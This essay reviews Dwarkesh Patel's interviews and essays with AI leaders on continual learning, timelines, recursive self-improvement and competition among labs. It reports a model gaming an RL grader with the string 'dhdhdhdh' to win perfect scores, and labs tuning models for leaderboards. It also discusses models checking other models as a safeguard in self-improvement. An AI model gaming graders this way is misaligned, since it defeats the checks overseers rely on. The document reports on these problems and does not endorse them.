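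People seem to transfer some of the day's experience into lasting memory while they sleep, and Karpathy said language models have nothing like this. A model could write reflections on what it has read and then train on them, but he said those reflections are too similar. If you ask a model ten times for its thoughts on a chapter, each answer looks reasonable, but all ten are nearly the same. Likewise, he said, ChatGPT has only about three jokes. Training on too much of its own writing makes a model worse.

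Karpathy was also scathing about RL, though he thought the earlier methods were much worse. When an attempt succeeds, training also strengthens any wrong turns the model took before it found the answer. After a minute of work, the only information the model gets is whether its answer was right, which he described as "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would go back over the solution and work out which parts had helped.

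AI companies have tried using a second model to grade each step, but the first model learns to exploit the grader's errors. Karpathy described a run in which the scores suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that was absent from the grader's training data and happened to get full marks. You can train the grader to reject that string, but there will always be others that it scores wrongly. He thought the field needed perhaps three to five more advances on the scale of RL.

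Karpathy's own programming also made him cautious. He had just written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a simple version of ChatGPT from start to finish. Coding agents were little help because they kept treating his code as ordinary code. He had written his own routine to keep eight chips in step, for example, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. Patel said this affected how soon an intelligence explosion like the one in *AI 2027* could happen. Karpathy agreed, and said his timelines were longer partly because models were not very good at writing code that nobody had written before.

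Karpathy had also seen how long it can take to turn a demonstration into a product. Around 2014, a Waymo car drove him around Palo Alto perfectly. He led the self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, and in October 2025 he still did not consider the problem solved. He called the process a "march of nines", in which going from 99% reliability to 99.9% takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%. Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. The nines matter even more for an agent that works in many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the agent will finish a hundred-step task without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so 90% of the time.

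Patel objected that self-driving teams had spent many of those years getting cars to recognize their surroundings and use some common sense, abilities that language models now provide. He suggested that bringing AI into a new job might be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy was not sure how much of those abilities the models provided without further work. He also pointed out that bad code can do almost unlimited damage.

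Karpathy's attitude to agents changed quickly. According to *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 夕小瑶科技说, he wrote in December 2025 that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. By March he had more or less stopped writing code by hand. He joined Anthropic in May. According to 杨's *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职* (2026), he planned to build a team there that would use Claude to speed up pretraining research. Seven months earlier he had told Patel that models were especially bad at this sort of work. In October 2026 he estimated that only about 5,000 people in the world had access to the strongest systems inside the labs. Neither article gives a new date for his employee-like agent.

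### Why teach a model Excel?

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) turned his complaint into an argument about what the AI companies themselves believed. They were paying an industry of suppliers for practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel wrote that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, because a person doesn't need to rehearse every program they might ever use. He argued that AGI is not near if models won't soon learn this way.

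One of the two replies Patel had heard was that teaching a skill once, in training, is more efficient than teaching it again for every customer. He agreed when it came to browsers and other common tools, but thought most jobs depend on things specific to one workplace. At a dinner, a biologist had described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook image classification problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because another lab prepares its slides differently, the biologist has many other small tasks, and nobody will build a training program for each of them.

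The other reply was that companies need all this training only to produce an automated AI researcher, and that millions of copies of it will then solve continual learning. Patel found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. He also questioned whether the companies believed this argument, since they were teaching models to make PowerPoint slides.

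One reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggested that OpenAI had hired people from Wall Street to create training data so that it could sell specialized models to rich customers. If so, the hiring is little evidence of how OpenAI expects to reach AGI. Another reader thought that practicing on enough different programs might teach a model how to learn, and proposed checking whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster. That would be more informative than guessing at the companies' intentions.

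Patel expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. He predicted that by 2030 AI companies would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars but would still not have automated all knowledge work.

### Superintelligence by 2030

Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* on 13 November 2026 that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. It would make so much progress in one year that superintelligence would follow by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away.

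Part of his evidence came from inside the companies. Besides METR's assessment of Anthropic, he cited OpenAI's report that the top 10% of its researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading over 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

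Mathematics had impressed Patel more. He had once asked Dario Amodei why models that know so much about many fields never connect two known ideas to make a discovery. In 2026 they did, and produced hundreds of important mathematical results. OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Patel recalled that as recently as 2023, a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers.

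The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He also thought this weakness would matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value an idea like group theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and they can find out by running it. Douglas believed that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because several researchers had already seen the promise of attention, its central mechanism. That kind of discovery takes persistence and a wide knowledge of other people's ideas, and models now have plenty of both.

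In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), from 24 November, Patel said that current AIs were still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". However, he had changed his mind about the order in which things would happen. In 2025 he thought models would have to learn like people before they could transform anything. Now he expected narrow systems that were very good at AI research to make as much progress in a year as the field had made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he expected that progress to produce a general learner. Kokotajlo had described a similar route to him in June 2025, and Patel had found it very implausible that December.

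Cindy Wu, a critic on X, objected that improving a score is the easy part. Wu thought most of the work of making AGI was defining a score that captures what you want and that a model can't game, then finding the data to go with it. Patel answered that AI research already has good measures, the best being how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which is what pretraining improves. He suggested others, such as how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. He added that real advances tend to show up on many measures at once. For example, Google's researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it also worked for images.

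Patel cited a study he had paid for, in which Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did, which supports Wu's view that much of the progress comes from data. But the gains from data came mostly from better ways of filtering text and generating synthetic data. AI researchers can do this work without expertise in any other field, and Patel expected AI to be able to do it too.

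His reply on measures is strongest for pretraining, where the score is hard to fake. It is weaker for the skills that companies add afterwards with RL, where Karpathy's grader gave full marks to "dhdhdhdh". It is weakest for Patel's test of on-the-job learning, because Patel would have to work with an AI video editor for six months before he could say whether it had learned the job.

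## What the heads of AI companies said

Patel also put his doubts about on-the-job learning to people who run AI companies or lead their research. They could see unreleased models and internal plans that outside forecasters had to guess at, but they had products to sell and investors to reassure.

### A model built from parts

In Patel's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, from February 2025, Dean described how a model might keep improving without being retrained from scratch. Gemini was already a mixture of experts, a network that sends each word through only some of its parts, so a math question used different weights from a question about cat pictures. But the parts were all the same size, and Google trained them together in one run. Adding text in more languages can mean leaving out some code, which makes the model worse at programming. Dean wanted a hundred teams to work on separate parts. One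 team could train a part on Southeast Asian languages, for example, and attach it to the main model.

He called this a form of continual learning. It could ease two of the problems that lead developers to freeze a model's weights. New training would do less damage to old skills if the other parts stayed unchanged, and a customer's private data could go into a part that only that customer uses. But someone would still have to collect the data and train each part, whereas a new employee learns by doing the job. Shazeer also saw a scientific reason to keep starting from scratch, since researchers learn what works by comparing complete training runs. Dean suggested freezing the model and swapping a single part instead, and Shazeer agreed that this might make research faster.

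AI models were then writing 25% of the characters that went into Google's code, and people checked them. Dean thought that within a year or two a researcher might describe an idea and have AI write the experiments. This was a good forecast, given how much of Anthropic's research Claude was leading by August 2026.

Patel suggested that if researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding something as important as the transformer, and AI makes the field a thousand times bigger, they would make a hundred such discoveries a year, or about two a week. Shazeer replied, "Maybe." He thought even a brilliant researcher's surest idea has about a 2% chance of working, so it helps to try many ideas. But he said that experiments at the largest scale would not speed up, and that improvements that work separately fail to work together about half the time.

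Dean said models could break a problem into ten steps and get everything right perhaps 80% of the time. He hoped for 90% on problems with 100 to 1,000 steps, and thought models might achieve this in two or three generations. If steps fail independently, the error rate per step would have to fall from 2.2% to about 0.1% for 100 steps, and to 0.01% for 1,000.

Shazeer was more optimistic. When Patel asked how much computing AI would use in 2030, Shazeer said world output would almost certainly be about a hundred times higher by then. To reach that level from 2025, the economy would have to grow to about two and a half times its size every year. Dean said he wasn't sure he completely agreed.

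Patel also asked both men about the danger of a feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. A flaw in an early model might carry through to one as capable as Dean, running in a million copies. Dean compared the problem to aircraft software, which engineers have learned to make very safe. Patel replied that nobody puts a 737 in a box for a couple of years and takes out version 1,000. Shazeer expected models to check each other, since finding a problem in a text is easier than writing it. Patel pointed out that AI would write the checkers too, and asked what test Google would run before letting Gemini 4 write its AI code.

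Neither of them named a test. Dean's safeguard was to have a person decide whether each change went into the main code. That works as long as people can follow the changes. But he also hoped AI would explore ideas 100 times faster, with researchers only "gently steering", which would give the people in charge far more to judge.

### Ten percent growth

Nadella proposed his test of 10% growth to Patel a week later. The number was loose, since in the same answer he also mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for rich countries. The world economy still grows by about 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in 23 years. At 10%, it would double in seven. Nadella overstated the gap by saying that rich countries' 2% growth was zero after inflation, since the usual 2% figure is already adjusted for inflation.

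Microsoft had its own reason to object to companies declaring that they had reached AGI. Under its contract with OpenAI at the time, OpenAI's board could make that declaration, and Microsoft would then have no rights to the technology. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would have to confirm any such declaration, and Microsoft secured its rights until 2032. Nadella's proposed test, economic growth, suited Microsoft well, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

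Nadella expected law and habit to slow AI down more than technology would. Somebody has to be liable for what an AI does, and he thought no society would let a person get away with saying "AI did that". Patel suggested that some country might have a more permissive legal system. Nadella answered that the world already knows how to deal with rogue states.

The title of *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is blunter than Nadella's answers support. When Patel asked whether AI would automate all cognitive labor, Nadella said that such labor keeps changing. If an AI sorts his email, his job becomes reviewing the three drafts it thinks he should see. Patel asked whether AI would ever do that as well. "It may," said Nadella, but then there would be a third thing to do. Patel brought up horses, which are still useful in a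 few places but no longer have millions of jobs. Nadella was claiming that people will always find new work, which is compatible with expecting extremely capable AI.

### Zuckerberg's code, open models and AI friends

In his April 2025 episode, Zuckerberg told Patel that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for the agents Meta was building to improve Llama, its family of models. He meant AI that would take a goal, run tests, find problems and write better code than the average very good engineer on the team, not autocomplete. His forecast was narrower than the episode's title, which says that AI will write most of Meta's code in 18 months.

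The 18 months ended in October 2026. By then AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so he was about right on quantity, at least for the industry. The comparison with a very good engineer was the bolder part of the forecast, and the share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of whether that part was right.

Zuckerberg found the case for an intelligence explosion "pretty compelling" but expected other things to hold it back, such as permits, power supplies and new chips. He gave the example of a Meta team that had tried to automate experiments on ranking ads and found that its engineers already had more good ideas than they could test. Each test needs hundreds of thousands or even millions of users, so even with three and a half billion users, Meta can run out of people to test on. More ideas would help only if they were better than those already waiting. Experiments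 on language models don't all need millions of users, but they face a similar queue for compute.

He also defended releasing models openly, so that anyone can download the weights and adapt them. One of his arguments was that this allows distillation, in which developers use a large model to train a smaller one. He said a model a tenth of the size could keep 90% or 95% of the larger model's intelligence. He also wanted the world to build on American models, because models carry values and one made under another government's influence might write code with hidden weaknesses. Openness also suited Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising and had less to lose than companies that sell access to their models.

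Zuckerberg worried that other companies would stop releasing open models if Meta did. He gave the example of Android, which Google had gradually closed. But in a July 2025 letter, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced, and Muse Spark, the model it released in April 2026, was closed.

The discussion of AI companions drew more criticism than any other part of the interview. Zuckerberg said the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15. He thought AI friends and therapists would probably not replace people, and that society would find the words to explain why they are valuable. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks You Don't Have Enough Friends* called him apparently clueless about the deceptive and harmful companions on Meta's own platform, and accused Patel of asking easy questions. The charge against Patel is a little harsh, because he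 told Zuckerberg he was worried by a demonstration of Meta's glasses in which short videos scrolled past at the edge of his vision during breakfast, and imagined an AI girlfriend on the other side. But he didn't ask about the companions Meta already had.

### Microsoft builds for everyone's models

By November 2025, Microsoft was spending enough to suggest that it took fast progress seriously. Nadella showed Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel around Fairwater 2, a data center in Atlanta that Microsoft designed to provide ten times the compute used to train GPT-5. Microsoft was linking it to other sites, including some in Wisconsin, so that a single training run could use them all.

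Nadella didn't want to build everything at once, because each new generation of chips needs different power and cooling. He also refused to design the buildings around one model, since a change in how researchers build models could make the whole network obsolete. If AI companies compete closely, Microsoft can rent computers to all of them and use whichever models suit its products. He warned that a company that makes a great model might suffer a "winner's curse", because it pays for the research and could then lose its advantage if someone copies the model.

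Dylan Patel gave figures suggesting that an early lead in AI may not last. At the end of 2024, GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, had nearly all of a market worth about $500 million a year. A year later the market was worth $5 billion to $6 billion, and Microsoft had less than a quarter of it. But Patel also said that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models (the share of revenue left after paying for the computing) rose from well under 40% to over 60% in 2025, even though good free models were available. If models were becoming interchangeable, competition should have pushed that margin down.

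Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* (2026) returned to whether Microsoft could manage without the leading models. Stratechery could find no documentation for using Microsoft's AI product Copilot Cowork with any models except Anthropic's. Microsoft had evidently found a supplier besides OpenAI, but this did not show that it could swap one model for another.

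### Sutskever on the two students

Ilya Sutskever contributed more to the success of scaling than almost anyone else Patel interviewed. He helped create AlexNet and GPT-3, and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), another Effective Altruism Forum post, notes that he helped briefly remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then left to found Safe Superintelligence. The company had raised $3 billion, and the public knew little else about it.

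Ilya Sutskever told Patel he was puzzled that models do so well on hard tests but have so little effect on the economy. He described asking a model to fix a bug. The model apologizes and introduces a second bug. When you point that out, it apologizes again and brings back the first, and this can keep repeating.

Sutskever suggested that RL might make models too single-minded, but he developed another explanation further. Companies use all the data they can get for pretraining, but in RL people have to choose which tasks to train on. They want the next model to look good when it comes out, so they take ideas from the tests, perhaps without meaning to. Patel said the researchers were then the ones doing the real "reward hacking." Zuckerberg had given him an example in April, when he said Meta's team could fairly easily tune a version of Llama 4 to rank near the top of Chatbot Arena, a popular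 leaderboard. The version Meta released ranked 35th.

Sutskever compared two students to explain why the skills models learn by training for tests don't carry over to other work. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because companies collect every programming problem ever set and then generate more.

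Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever said only that such people have "it", and that he had known one at university. The analogy describes good generalization without explaining where it comes from. But it fits what happened in 2026, when AI could settle famous mathematical problems and still couldn't do a video editor's job.

Sutskever had a partial explanation for how people learn so quickly. He thought they have a very reliable value function, a running estimate of success like the one Sutton's temporal difference learning depends on. If you lose a piece in chess, you don't have to finish the game to know that you made a mistake. Likewise, a model that spends a thousand steps on a math problem and concludes that its approach won't work could learn immediately not to try that approach.

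Patel mentioned a difficulty from the work on R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A model may struggle to learn which half-finished lines of reasoning are promising, because there are so many possible ones. Sutskever said this doubt showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". But he didn't think value functions, which estimate how promising a half-finished attempt is, were the whole answer, because a model can learn the same things without them, only more slowly.

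He thought people's value functions might depend on emotion. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions.

Sutskever said evolution could explain some of why people learn better than models. He remembered that at five he could recognize cars well enough to drive, and our ancestors had needed good eyesight for millions of years. But people also learn algebra and programming better than models do, and our ancestors didn't need either, so he concluded that the brain must have a better general way of learning. He had ideas about what it was but wouldn't discuss them, because companies no longer share such things freely. He also said neurons might do more computing than researchers think, which would make the problem harder.

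### From scaling back to research

Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. After GPT-3, companies knew that training a bigger network with more data and compute would give a better model. This was a much safer way to spend money than asking researchers to find new ideas, so everyone did it. But the supply of text is limited, and he didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thought the field was going back to research, with much bigger computers.

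This view also suited the interests of Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence. Patel said that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. Sutskever replied that his rivals have to divide their compute among many products and projects. He also argued that new ideas don't need the largest computers. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel answered that people recognized the transformer's importance only after others had tried it at larger and larger scales. A small company might therefore find the right idea without being able to recognize it.

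Sutskever expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". Patel took this to mean that progress would stall. A few days after the episode, Sutskever clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. His clarified claim is more plausible but harder to test. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before would count against a stall, but it doesn't show whether they can learn an unfamiliar job as a person does.

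He forecast that a system that could learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or 2030 to 2045. He imagined something like a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who could be sent off to become a programmer or a doctor, rather than a finished mind that already knew every job. Even people are not AGIs in that sense, he said, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and have to learn as they go. The system would make mistakes at first, and learning from them would be part of releasing it.

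That made it harder to defend his company's original plan to build superintelligence without releasing anything along the way. Sutskever still liked being out of what he called the rat race, but over the previous year he had come to think it more important to release AI gradually. He said people find it very hard to imagine powerful AI from an essay and have to see it. Patel added that planes and the Linux operating system became safer because people used them, found the faults and fixed them. Sutskever predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, rival companies would work together on safety and governments would want to act.

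On alignment, Sutskever suggested building an AI that cares about all sentient life. He thought this might be easier than making it care only about people, because the AI would be sentient itself and might understand others with the same circuits it used to understand itself, as people seem to. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them, so humans would be a tiny minority of those it cared about. Sutskever conceded that his goal might not be the best one. He also wanted some limit on the power of the strongest systems but didn't know how to impose one.

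He connected alignment with the rest of his argument. An AI that learns human values from examples and then misapplies them in a new situation has also failed to generalize. Better generalization might therefore help with safety, but it wouldn't be enough by itself, because an AI can understand what people want without wanting it.

### Would the first company to solve it win?

Patel had raised the same worry with Nadella and Sutskever. If one company could pool what copies of its model learned in every occupation, more customers would make the model better, which would attract still more customers, and rivals might never catch up.

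Nadella told Patel that if a single model were used everywhere, had access to all the data and learned continuously, it would be "game set match and you shut shop". But he didn't think this would happen. Developers already used several coding models, just as companies use several kinds of database. He expected a model to gain from its users' data in some industries and countries, but not in all of them at once. In February he had also said that corporate buyers insist on more than one supplier.

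Sutskever expected companies to specialize. One might spend heavily to make its AI superb at litigation, and the others would decide that learning the same skills wasn't worth it. Patel replied that this would happen only if several companies got a human-like learner at about the same time. Otherwise, the first company to get one could assign a copy to every specialty. Sutskever called this a valid argument and said only that he still had a strong intuition that companies would specialize.

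Patel gave a better answer himself in his December 2025 essay, where he wrote that he no longer expected continual learning to arrive suddenly and fully solved. He expected it to improve over years, as models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt had done since GPT-3. The first company to make some progress would release the result, and rivals would work out how it was done and soon have their own versions. He added that earlier advantages of this kind, such as having more users to learn from, had done little to reduce competition.

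His answer depends on how easily rivals can work out the method from the product. Sutskever had told him that rivals would learn from the first success that something different was possible, but not how to do it. A rival that copied the method would still lack what the first company's model had already learned. A million copies working at human speed for six months would accumulate half a million years of experience. The size of that advantage depends on how soon more experience stops helping and whether customers let the company keep what its model learns from them.

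By November 2026, Patel had come to expect that AI would become very good at AI research before it could learn ordinary jobs. One company could then pull ahead inside its own laboratory, before customers or their data mattered much. Sutskever had doubted how much a million copies of himself would help a company, because research needs people who think differently from one another. He also thought models from different companies are so alike because they learn from the same data in pretraining.
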